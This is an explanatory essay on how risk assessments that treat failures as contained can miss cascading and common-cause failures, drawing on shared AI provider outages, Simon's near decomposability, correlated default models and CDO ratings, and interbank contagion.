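# Contained and cascading failure in AI risk assessment

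## What it means to treat a failure as contained

A risk assessment is an organised estimate of what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how much harm would follow. Companies that develop AI models, their regulators and the organisations that buy their services all carry out such assessments, and all must decide which consequences to count. An assessor who counts only the consequences inside some boundary, such as one company, one model or one sector of the economy, assumes, explicitly or not, that a failure's consequences will stay there. This is called a containment assumption. It is often reasonable, but it fails when a disruption spreads from one organisation to the next or when a single cause strikes many organisations at once.

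Suppose a bank, a hospital and a water utility all buy access to the same AI service. The bank uses it to screen payments for fraud, the hospital to draft discharge letters, and the utility to schedule repair crews. One morning the service stops for eight hours. Each organisation keeps a risk register, a list of possible failures with an estimate of the loss from each, and each register has an entry for this event. The bank's entry lists delayed payments and overtime for the staff who check them by hand, the hospital's lists slower discharges, and the utility's lists a backlog of repairs.

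All three entries may be accurate and still miss much of the loss, because nobody is responsible for recording the combined event. The hospital's manager assumes that the utility will repair burst mains at the usual pace. The utility's manager plans to hire outside contractors, who want same-day payment through a bank that is now checking payments by hand. If all three organisations intend to switch to the same second AI provider, that provider may not have enough capacity for them.

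The example is invented, but part of it has happened. The AI services ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, errors began at about 13:23 UTC for Claude, 13:30 for Grok and shortly before 15:00 for ChatGPT. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue and OpenAI a routing error, while SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in June that Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX, so one rival was supplying another. No public evidence ties that arrangement to the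 outages, and their timing may have been a coincidence.

The cause made little difference to customers on the day. The usual defence against losing a supplier is to switch to another, but a firm that planned to replace Claude with ChatGPT could have found both unreliable for about half an hour. The cause matters much more to an assessor, because a shared weakness may recur far more often than a coincidence.

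### The steps of an assessment, and why it needs a boundary

An assessor begins with a hazard, something capable of causing harm, such as a faulty software update to the AI service. The assessor then traces the pathway from hazard to harm. In this example, the update stops the service, which stops the fraud screen and delays payments. In work on AI, a description of the steps by which a system could lead to a particular harm is called a threat model. Finally, the assessor estimates the probability that the whole pathway will occur in a given period, and the severity of the harm if it does.

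Multiplying probability by severity gives an average loss, which can hide tail risk, the probability of very large losses. An activity that costs €1 million every year has the same average annual loss as one that costs €1 billion once in a thousand years. The second has far more tail risk, and a single €1 billion loss could bankrupt an organisation that can absorb €1 million a year indefinitely.

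The last step is to compare the estimate with a threshold, a level at which somebody has to act. A harm threshold is an amount of death, injury or economic loss above which a risk counts as severe or catastrophic. A capability threshold is a level of AI model ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Developers set out both kinds in their frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The wording varies by company.

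An assessment needs a boundary because pathways have no natural end. A late discharge letter keeps a bed occupied, which delays an operation, which keeps a patient off work. An assessor who followed every branch would never finish, and two assessors who stopped at different points would report different severities for the same hazard. A boundary also limits the assessment to what the organization can act on, since a bank, for example, can buy a second fraud screen but cannot repair water mains.

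An assessor who draws a boundary around a failure can underestimate both its severity, by leaving out harm to outsiders, and its probability, by leaving out causes from outside the boundary, such as the failure of a supplier's supplier.

### Four boundaries

People who call an assessment narrow may have any of four boundaries in mind.

One way to treat a failure as contained is to assess each type of hazard separately. A developer may have one team study whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon and another study whether it could help somebody break into computers. Each team can recruit specialists and design tests suited to its subject, but neither is responsible for studying how a cyberattack could disable hospitals during an epidemic.

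A second boundary is drawn around a single model or its developer. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) finds this boundary in the European Union's AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps). A smaller model embedded deep in critical infrastructure could fall below that threshold. The paper argues that assessors should also consider several models failing together, as well as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make the same errors. Under such a monoculture, a biased model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time, although each employer or lender would see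 only its own mistakes.

Assessors also have to decide where an incident ends, which can be hard. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages within one week in November 2026. The Trump administration said it had "zero" indication of a link, but its director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP the month before. Senator Mark Warner saw good reason to believe that efforts to make systems safer had caused the disruptions. If Clayton and Warner are right, some of these incidents had a common background even though none set off another. Microsoft's account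 counts against a single explanation for the whole week, because the company traced its failure to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, before the PHP alert.

The last boundary is the sector where the harm occurs. A banking supervisor counts losses to banks and a health regulator counts harm to patients, so a payment failure that leaves a clinic without supplies may appear in neither total.

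An assessment can be closed in one of these senses and open in another. A developer that estimates how many people might die if its model helped somebody release a pathogen counts deaths in every sector, but looks at only one model and one type of hazard. An assessment in finance could have the opposite limits. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reported that in August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors threats to the financial system, urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Supervisors could act on that advice with a stress test, which assumes a severe shock and works out whether institutions would withstand it. Such a test would cover multiple firms and AI providers, but could still leave out effects on other sectors,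 such as hospitals.

An assessment can account for harm entering a sector from outside without accounting for harm that spreads from that sector to others. Researchers at the European Central Bank considered how changes at companies outside finance could affect banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). They also found that a common AI provider could expose banks and asset managers to the same risks even when those firms used AI for different tasks. Harm that spreads outward, such as from a bank to a water utility, needs a separate estimate.

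### Coupling, cascade, common cause and systemic risk

A coupling is a link through which the state of one system changes the state of another. The standard vocabulary for such links comes from *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). Under its definitions, which Petit and Lewis (2015) quote, a dependency runs one way and an interdependency runs both ways. The hospital depends on the utility for water, but the utility can pump water without the hospital. The bank and the utility are interdependent if the bank cools its computers with the utility's water and the utility pays its contractors through the bank.

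A coupling can exist for years without doing damage, whereas a cascade is a sequence of events in which one failure causes further failures in other parts or sectors. For example, if the bank's own computers break down while the AI service is working normally, the utility cannot pay its contractors, a burst main goes unrepaired, and the hospital loses its water. The FAA's outage in November 2026 included a short cascade. A fault in the agency's network stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, and airlines then cancelled and delayed flights as they tried to recover.

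In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a cause, without one bringing down the next. For example, when the AI service stops, the bank, the hospital and the utility all lose it in the same minute. The difference from a cascade is that the other parts would still have failed if the first had kept working. In the cascade, a working bank would have kept water flowing to the hospital, but in the AI outage, the hospital would still have lost the service it uses for discharge letters even if the bank had its own fraud screen.

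Whether the same failure counts as a common cause or a cascade can depend on where the assessor draws the system's boundary. An assessor who studies only the three customers sees a common cause from outside, while one who also includes the AI provider sees a one-step cascade from the provider to its customers. Only the second assessor has a reason to ask how likely the provider is to fail.

*Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) notes that common-cause failures can start cascades. It also describes escalating failures, in which a problem in one infrastructure worsens or prolongs an independent failure in another.

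*Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* describes escalating failures. One would occur here if a main happened to burst on the morning of the AI outage and the utility took a day longer to repair it because the scheduling tool was down.

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one of its members. The idea comes from finance, and Hacker and colleagues cite two definitions. Steven Schwarcz's requires a cascade, in which an event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott require only that the entire system break down, by whatever route. On their broader reading, which matches the definition given here, a city has suffered a systemic failure if its residents cannot make payments, get treatment or draw water, whether through a cascade or a common cause.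 Isolated failures at three organisations would not count. AI laws use the term in other senses.

### Kinds of link, and how much slack they have

Rinaldi and colleagues wrote about infrastructure such as power, transport and telecommunications. They cited the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite as evidence that trouble in one infrastructure spreads to others, and sorted the links between infrastructures into four classes, which can overlap. Penn State World Campus teaches the scheme to health care planning students, using the original examples.

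| Class | What makes the link | Original example | Counterpart in the AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Each system needs the other's material output | A railway and a coal-fired power plant supply each other | The bank cools its computers with the utility's water |
| Cyber | A system needs information that arrives over a network | Computers control power grids and manage railcars | All three customers need the AI service's output |
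| Geographic | One local event can affect every system nearby | A power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge | The bank and the AI provider have computers in the same building |
| Logical | The link works by some other mechanism, typically human decisions | Cheap petrol draws holidaymakers onto the roads and causes congestion | News of the outage leads customers of other banks to withdraw money |

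The geographic class does not fit the definition of coupling well. Electricity in a power line has no effect on messages in the cable beside it, but damage to the bridge that carries them cuts both. Proximity can therefore lead to common-cause failure. Customers of one AI provider are in a similar position, since they can lose service together even if they are hundreds of miles apart and have no dealings with each other. An assessor who maps only the flows between organisations will miss this exposure.

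Logical links are the ones analysts most often neglect. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) observes that most studies concentrate on physical and cyber links and group the logical ones under a catch-all category of "human factors". On Clayton's account, the NSA outage involved a logical link. People learned of the flaws in PHP and decided to install repairs quickly, and the network went down because some systems failed to restart, not because of the flaws themselves.

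Links differ in how much slack they have, as well as in class. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies make serious accidents all but inevitable because they combine two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes as a condition in which no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. The second is tight coupling, which means that a process must finish within a certain time once it has started, leaving little chance to pause or improvise. A bank that must approve a card payment in seconds is tightly coupled to its fraud screen. A hospital is only loosely coupled to its AI service if staff can write discharge letters by hand for a day. Perrow also warned that extra safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident; at Chernobyl, tests of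 a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Some safety engineers agree with much of this analysis but think Perrow is too pessimistic about what good design can achieve.

### The disagreement over AI

Serious people disagree about whether those who assess AI draw their boundaries so tightly that they miss failures that spread between sectors or strike many at once. They also disagree about whether the missed failures are large enough to change the assessors' conclusions.

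Hacker and colleagues argue that defining systemic risk by the abilities of single models ignores decades of research in finance, where the danger came from interactions. Bailey's call to prepare for simultaneous disruption reflects a similar concern. On this view, an assessor can examine every model and firm correctly and still underestimate the danger, because some of it arises only when they interact.

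One argument for assessing failures separately is that most of them stop. Staff fall back on manual work, customers find another supplier, and engineers restore the service, as they did within hours on 3 September 2026. A narrow assessment also has a definite subject that specialists can test and outsiders can check. Wider assessments are harder to test and check. Michele Loi and colleagues, whose work Hacker and colleagues discuss, point out that different disciplines can model the same systemic risk in incompatible but legitimate ways, and that regulators have no principled way to choose between them. Other critics expect overlapping laws to produce duplicate or conflicting assessments.

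Much of this dispute can be tested against evidence. It depends on how strongly AI services and their users are coupled, how many users share a cause of failure, and whether people can find substitutes faster than the damage spreads.

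## When risks can safely be assessed one at a time

An assessor who studies ten sectors separately needs ten estimates. Including the effects of each pair of sectors on each other requires 45 more, and including every combination of two or more sectors raises that 45 to 1,013. Most of those combinations have never occurred, so many of the estimates would be guesses. The argument for separate assessment is that, in many systems, nearly all of these combined effects are too small to matter.

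### Strong links inside, weak links between

The best-known version of this argument is in Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which calls a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are strong and the links between the parts are weak but not negligible. Over a short period, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, the others do affect it, but only through their overall condition, so an analyst can ignore the detail of what happens inside them.

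Simon's example is a building in which good insulation separates the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature. Someone predicting a room's temperature over the next few hours can therefore ignore the other rooms. A prediction for the next week has to include them, but one thermometer per room is enough.

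An analyst can record how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles in a table, or matrix. Once the analyst groups the cubicles by room, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and no number outside the blocks exceeds some small value ε. A theorem restated in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* shows that, for any error the analyst will tolerate, a small enough ε keeps the system's basic patterns of change (its eigenvectors) within that error of those of a completely separated system. Somebody has to measure the links in a real system to find out whether it meets this condition. According to *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025), the links inside parts should be orders of magnitude stronger than the links between them.

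Simon also had a reason to expect such systems to be common. In his example, two watchmakers make watches with 1,000 parts each. One builds stable units of ten parts and then joins the units, while the other has to start again from single parts after every interruption. If there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Complex systems are therefore much more likely to arise if they form from stable units. Simon suggested that, as a rule, "most things are only weakly connected with most other things".

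This reasoning supports many ordinary risk registers. For example, during an eight-hour AI outage, a hospital can reasonably ignore a water utility's repair backlog if it would take days to affect the hospital's taps.

Simon named consumption as an exception. Industries trade mostly with a few other industries, but consumption has strong links to most of them. An AI service with customers in every sector could be another exception. Simon also conceded that the world may look nearly decomposable partly because people fail to notice or understand the systems that are not. *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies non-linear causation as a further problem. In the building, halving the temperature difference between two rooms halves the flow of heat, so a weak link has a weak effect. But a weak link could have a large effect if a trickle of warm air could set off a fire alarm and empty the building.

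### Averages add up even when failures coincide

Weak links between parts limit cascades but don't protect against a common cause. Simon assumes that the outside walls of his building let no heat through. Without that assumption, a heatwave could warm every room at once, however good the insulation between them.

An assessor can add up the average losses from separate risks even when they share a common cause. Suppose that two sectors each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing €1 billion. Assessed separately, each has an average annual loss of €10 million, for a total of €20 million. If the failures are independent, exactly one sector fails in 1.98 percent of years and both fail in 0.01 percent, so the average loss is €19.8 million plus €0.2 million, or €20 million. If the sectors always fail together, they lose €2 billion in 1 percent of years, which also averages €20 million. In general,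 the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, whether or not the losses are correlated.

The probability of a very large loss does not behave this way. Suppose ten sectors each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. There are 252 ways to choose five sectors out of ten, so if the failures are independent, the chance of exactly five is 252 × 0.01^5 × 0.99^5. Adding the much smaller chances of six to ten failures gives a chance of about 2.4 in 100 million that at least five sectors fail.

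Now suppose that a tenth of each sector's risk comes from one shared cause that affects all ten sectors. This cause has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each year, and each sector's own causes account for the remaining 0.9 percent or so.

| | All failures independent | A tenth of each sector's risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Each sector's chance of failure per year | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Expected number of failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
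| Years with no failure | 90.4 percent | 91.3 percent |
| Years with five or more failures | About 2.4 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

Five or more sectors now fail together about 41,000 times as often, yet every entry in every sector's risk register is still correct. Experience would not quickly reveal the problem either, because years without failures become slightly more common and the shared cause has only a 3 percent chance of occurring in any given 30-year period.

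The shared cause can have a large effect without hitting every sector. If it hit only four randomly chosen sectors at a time and still made up a tenth of each sector's risk, five or more sectors would fail together about once in 7,600 years. The size of the shared fraction matters a great deal, which is why nuclear engineers try to estimate it and why correlated mortgage defaults did so much damage to banks.

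### Preparing for a bad year

Banking rules treat average losses separately from extreme ones. Under the international rules explained in the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), expected losses on loans are a running cost, which banks cover through provisions and the interest they charge. Banks hold capital to absorb losses above that level, which are rare but can be very large.

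The Committee nevertheless wanted banks to work out the capital for each loan separately, because assessing the whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. It therefore included the shared cause in the estimate for each loan. A formula converts a borrower's average probability of default into the probability of default in a very bad year, one expected once in a thousand years. If the correlation between borrowers' assets is 0.2, for example, an average probability of 1 percent becomes about 15 percent. The bank then adds up the losses it would expect on each loan in that bad year.

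An assessor of the ten sectors could similarly estimate what each would lose if the shared cause struck, then add up the losses. But the Basel formula assumes that a bank has many small loans and that a single factor drives all their shared risk. It does not account for a bank that has lent heavily to one industry, a problem the Committee left to banks and their supervisors.

Insurers now face the same difficulty with AI. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reported that Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, thinks the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not a thousand losses at once from an upstream failure. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* gave the number as 1,000 or 10,000 claims. Rosanes (2026),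 in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reported a warning from researchers at Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that insurers also cannot assume clients with different AI providers will have independent losses.

### When one failure changes the cost of another

So far, we have assumed that the damage from each failure doesn't depend on whether anything else fails. When it does depend on other failures, assessing risks separately can get even the average damage wrong.

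Suppose that a region has three emergency departments and that two of them each have a 1 percent chance of closing in a given year. If one closes, ambulances take its patients elsewhere, at a cost of €10 million. If both close, the third department cannot take everyone, and delayed treatment adds another €500 million. The total loss is:

L = aX + bY + cXY

Here X is 1 if the first department closes and 0 if it stays open, and Y is defined the same way for the second. The numbers a and b are the losses when only the first or only the second closes, and c is the extra loss when both close. The average loss is a times the chance that the first closes, plus b times the chance that the second closes, plus c times the chance that both do.

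Separate assessments leave out the last term and give €200,000 a year. If the closures are independent, both happen in 0.01 percent of years, which adds €50,000 and brings the average to €250,000. If a tenth of each department's risk comes from a shared cause, both close in about 0.108 percent of years, which adds €540,000 instead and brings the average to €740,000. Correlation therefore almost triples the average here, although it made no difference to the average in the ten-sector example.

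Evidence from hospitals suggests that the harm done by closing an emergency department depends on how busy the neighbouring hospitals already are. Hsia and Shen (2019), in *Emergency Department Closures And Openings*, studied more than 1.1 million American heart-attack patients treated between 2001 and 2013. They looked at hospitals whose nearest neighbouring emergency department had closed, leaving the next one at least 30 minutes further away. Patients became about 8 percent more likely to die within a year at hospitals that were already busy, but 18 percent less likely at hospitals with more room, possibly because staff got more practice. The second estimate is imprecise, and the fall could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 10 percentage points.

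Hurried staff may be one reason for the harm. *Drivers, adaptations, and public impacts of hospital closures* describes an analysis of over 14 million patient visits, which found that nearby hospitals absorbed the extra demand mainly by spending less time on each patient, and that deaths within 30 days rose.

These harms can also fall outside the risk register of the organisation that failed. In May 2021, ransomware disabled the computers of a San Diego hospital group for about four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35 percent and the median wait for a treatment area rose from 21 to 31 minutes, although stroke patients did not wait longer for scans. Daily visits stayed above their earlier level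 after the attack ended, so part of the increase may have had another cause.

Interactions between parts of a system can weaken over time. *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes* (Ridha, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found mixed results, with harm to neighbouring hospitals often fading after one to four years as they adapted. In Simon's building, by contrast, the rooms are nearly independent at first and affect each other later. Emergency departments strongly affect each other from the first day of a closure, because ambulances must take patients elsewhere, and the effect weakens as hospitals add beds and staff. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a disruption is contained just because it is short.

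The interaction can also be negative. Ecologists call combined effects synergistic when they exceed the sum of the separate effects and antagonistic when they fall short of it, according to *Interactions among multiple stressors vary with exposure duration and biological response*. Suppose a failed payment network costs a bank €10 million and a failed fraud screen costs it €4 million. If the network is down, there are no payments to screen, so the second failure adds nothing and c is minus €4 million. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, separate assessments give an average loss of €140,000 a year. If the two always fail together, the average is €100,000. Unless a failure does some good, separate assessments can overstate the combined loss by no more than the smaller of the two losses, but there is no such limit on how much they can understate it when the interaction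 is positive.

Assessors often leave out interactions. *Safeguarding marine protected areas from cumulative effects* found that 76.6 percent of the assessments it reviewed added the effects of different pressures together. Work on AI has a formula that includes interactions but lacks the data to fill it in. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include a coefficient for each pair of risk factors, but they say that neither the equation nor its coefficients are calibrated.

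Very large losses can interact even if the physical damage does not, because people who have already lost a great deal find it harder to give up more. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two future catastrophes, each of which would halve a society's consumption. The society would give up 33 percent of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe if it faced no other, and 40 percent if it faced both. It would give up 60 percent to prevent both, which is less than twice 40. If preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but the society does best by paying for only one. The same analysis supports assessing projects separately when they are small compared with the economy and not too numerous, such as a dam to protect one area from floods.

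### Which estimate a decision needs

An assessor can find out which estimate a decision needs by imagining two failures in different years, then moving them into the same year. If the total damage and its consequences stay the same, the average is enough, and the assessor can calculate it from separate assessments. If the total damage stays the same but the decision-maker could not withstand both losses at once, the decision depends on the probability of very large total losses. If the total damage changes, the losses interact, and even the average requires a joint estimate.

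| Decision | Depends on | What the assessor has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How much a utility should budget for routine repairs | The average | The probability and cost of each failure |
| How much capital an insurer needs to cover AI claims | The tail | The same, plus how many clients share a cause of failure |
| How many spare emergency beds a region should keep | Interacting losses | The same, plus the extra harm when departments close together |

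Whether risks can safely be assessed one at a time depends on who is deciding as well as on what fails. An eight-hour AI outage may be a running cost for each affected bank but a tail risk for the insurer that covers them all.

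## How finance misjudged correlated defaults and linked banks

Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, banks and rating agencies knew that borrowers could default together, and they had formulas for estimating how often this would happen. They trusted those estimates too much and relied on them to build vast quantities of supposedly safe securities. Supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was safe on its own, so few people asked what would happen if all the banks tried to protect themselves at once.

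### Value at risk

Banks commonly measured their trading risk by value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. Suppose a bank holds €1 billion of shares and bonds whose daily changes in value follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 percent. Its one-day value at risk at the 99 percent level is about €23 million, which means the bank should lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred.

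That figure does not measure how bad the remaining one day in a hundred could be. In the earlier example of ten sectors, the annual value at risk at the 99 percent level is one failed sector with or without a shared cause of failure, but the shared cause makes it far more likely that five or more sectors fail together.

Banks estimated value at risk from past prices, as though their own trades would not affect future prices. This assumption is reasonable for one bank on an ordinary day, but not when many banks hold the same assets and sell them for the same reason.

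### The Gaussian copula

A lender with a pool of loans needs to know how often its borrowers will default together. *On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) described a convenient way to calculate this from each borrower's default probability and a correlation for each pair of borrowers.

The method gives each borrower a random score from a normal distribution, and the borrower defaults if the score is low enough. For a borrower with a 1 percent chance of defaulting within a year, the cut-off is −2.33, because 1 percent of a normal distribution lies below that point. The scores are correlated, so a low score for one borrower makes a low score for another more likely. The probability that borrowers A and B both default is:

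P(A and B) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(q_A), Φ⁻¹(q_B), ρ)

Here q_A and q_B are the separate default probabilities, Φ⁻¹ turns each into a cut-off, and Φ₂ is the probability that two normal scores with correlation ρ both fall below their cut-offs. If each borrower has a 1 percent chance of default and ρ is 0.3, both default about 0.056 percent of the time, more than five times as often as independent borrowers would. Statisticians call a function that joins separate probabilities this way a copula. This one is Gaussian because it uses the normal distribution.

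Li did not present it as the only choice. The paper calls independence "obviously not realistic", since defaults rise in recessions, but it also states that separate default probabilities are compatible with many different joint ones. Among the alternatives it lists is a mixture copula, which treats borrowers as independent most of the time and as perfectly correlated the rest of the time, much like the shared cause in the ten-sector example. The two copulas can agree about fairly risky borrowers and disagree about very safe ones:

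| Each borrower's chance of default | Chance that B defaults if A does, Gaussian copula | Chance that B defaults if A does, mixture copula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.6 percent | 5.6 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 percent | 4.6 percent |

An analyst could not determine which copula was right from data on pairs of borrowers who each had a 1-in-100 chance of default, yet the copulas' estimates of joint default differ by a factor of about eleven for the safest borrowers. Under the Gaussian copula, defaults get closer to being independent as they become rarer.

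In one of Li's examples, a contract that pays one dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years is worth about 58 cents if their defaults are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated. Li also recommended taking default probabilities from current market prices, partly because rating agencies had reacted slowly to the Asian financial crisis. Market prices are more up to date than default records, but in a calm market they may reflect the same optimism that lenders feel.

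### How a top rating depended on correlation

Rating agencies used versions of this model for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and divide the right to repayment into slices called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses and the senior tranche takes the last.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two bonds, each of which pays $1 or defaults. The junior tranche pays only if both bonds survive, while the senior tranche fails only if both default. If each bond has a 10 percent chance of default and the two are independent, the senior tranche has a 1 percent chance of failing. If they always default together, it has a 10 percent chance, and the pooling has achieved nothing. In general:

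P(both default) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each bond has a 10 percent chance of default, a default correlation of only 0.1 raises the senior tranche's chance of failure from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the risk by almost half, even with the correct default probability for each bond.

Banks could also create a CDO-squared by pooling the riskier tranches of many CDOs and dividing them again. To test how errors affected both kinds of security, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and the default correlation within each pool was 0.2. The middle tranche of each pool took losses between 6 and 12 percent of the pool's value, and the senior tranche took losses above 12 percent. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it in the same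 way. The table gives the rating each security should have received if one of the assumptions was wrong.

| Security | Original assumptions | Correlation of 0.4 | Correlation of 0.6 | 7.5 percent chance of default | 10 percent chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, senior tranche | AAA | A+ | BBB- | AAA | A+ |
| CDO, middle tranche | BBB- | BB- | B+ | B+ | CCC |
| CDO-squared, middle tranche | AAA | B+ | C | BBB- | Below the scale |

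The ordinary senior tranche could lose its top rating without losing much of its value, because it lost money only after losses exceeded 12 percent of the pool. The CDO-squared was far more fragile. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the expected payment on its AAA-rated middle tranche by 25 percent, and doubling the bonds' default probability cut it by half. The simulation may even understate the risk of real securities, because it kept defaults in different pools independent, whereas many real pools held American mortgages, whose borrowers were all exposed to falling house prices.

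These fragile securities had become common by the time house prices fell. The share of CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006, according to figures from the rating agency Moody's. About 60 percent of all structured products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds.

According to historical data from the rating agency Fitch, an AAA-rated corporate bond had a 0.19 percent chance of defaulting within ten years. Investors who expected similar safety from structured products were disappointed. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 14 percent of the AAA-rated tranches of CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt. Of 30 such AAA-rated tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell to junk status. An index of BBB-rated mortgage securities fell from a high of 98.35 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August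 2008. Downgrades and panic prices are not defaults, and some securities may have paid out more than their market price implied. But if the AAA ratings had correctly implied a default rate of 0.02 percent a year, they should rarely have collapsed within months.

Correlation was only one of the errors. In a conference call in March 2007, Fitch staff told an investment firm that their model assumed house prices would keep rising, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period. Falling prices made individual defaults more likely, made them happen together, and reduced what lenders could recover from each one, so three inputs to the model were wrong for the same reason.

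### Why selling to look safer can backfire

Banks themselves held many of the AAA-rated tranches, partly because international rules required only half as much capital (a bank's own funds, as opposed to borrowed money) against them as against other investment-grade securities. Supervisors checked that each bank had enough capital. System-level, or macroprudential, supervision also considers how banks' attempts to protect themselves affect other banks.

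Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi (2017), in *Network models of financial systemic risk*, describe how forced asset sales can spread losses between banks that have never lent to each other. A bank whose capital falls below the required share of its assets has to sell some of them. The sale lowers their price, which reduces the capital of every other bank that holds the same assets.

Suppose many identical banks each hold €100 million of the same bonds, funded by €92 million of debt and €8 million of capital. The rules require capital of at least 7 percent of assets. If the bonds lose 2 percent of their value, each bank has €98 million of assets and €6 million of capital, a ratio of 6.1 percent. If one bank sells €12.3 million of bonds and repays debt with the money, its ratio returns to 7 percent.

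If all the banks do this and push the price down by a further 2 percent, each has €84 million of bonds and €4.3 million of capital left, a ratio of 5.1 percent, which is lower than before it sold anything. Yet a bank that kept its bonds while the others sold would have ended at 4.2 percent, so selling was the best choice for each bank. A supervisor looking at one bank would approve of the sale, while one looking at all of them might prefer to relax the requirement temporarily or to demand more capital in good years.

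Automated traders produced a much faster spiral of selling in the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Banks also have reason to neglect harm to others when they lend. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2013) found that banks in its model consider how their failure would affect their immediate creditors, but not how it would affect the rest of the network.

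### Three banks that cannot pay each other

When one bank fails to pay another, the loss can travel in a circle and return to the first. The economists Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published a method in 2001 for working out who ends up paying what. As Caccioli and colleagues explain it, no bank can pay more than it has, its owners keep nothing until it has paid its debts, and a bank that cannot pay in full pays every creditor the same fraction. The payment by bank i is therefore:

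p_i = min(e_i + Σ_j Π_ji p_j, p̄_i)

Here e_i is bank i's cash from outside the network, p̄_i is the total it owes, and Π_ji is the share of bank j's debt owed to bank i. Each bank pays the lesser of what it owes and what it has.

Consider three banks, with all amounts in millions of euros:

| Bank | Outside cash | Owes | Is owed | Left over if everyone pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 to B, 50 to C | 40 by B, 20 by C | 10 |
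| B | 36 | 40 to A, 40 to C | 50 by A | 6 |
| C | 10 | 20 to A | 50 by A, 40 by B | 80 |

Bank A now loses €28 million on loans to property developers and has only €22 million of outside cash. Even if B and C pay in full, A has 22 + 40 + 20 = €82 million, so it cannot pay the €100 million it owes. It pays B and C €41 million each. That leaves B with 36 + 41 = €77 million to pay debts of €80 million, so B defaults too and pays A €38.5 million instead of €40 million. A can now pay only €80.5 million, which reduces B's payments again.

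Each round of losses is a quarter of the previous one, and the payments settle at €80 million from A and €76 million from B. B has defaulted even though its outside cash never changed. C pays its €20 million in full and has €68 million left.

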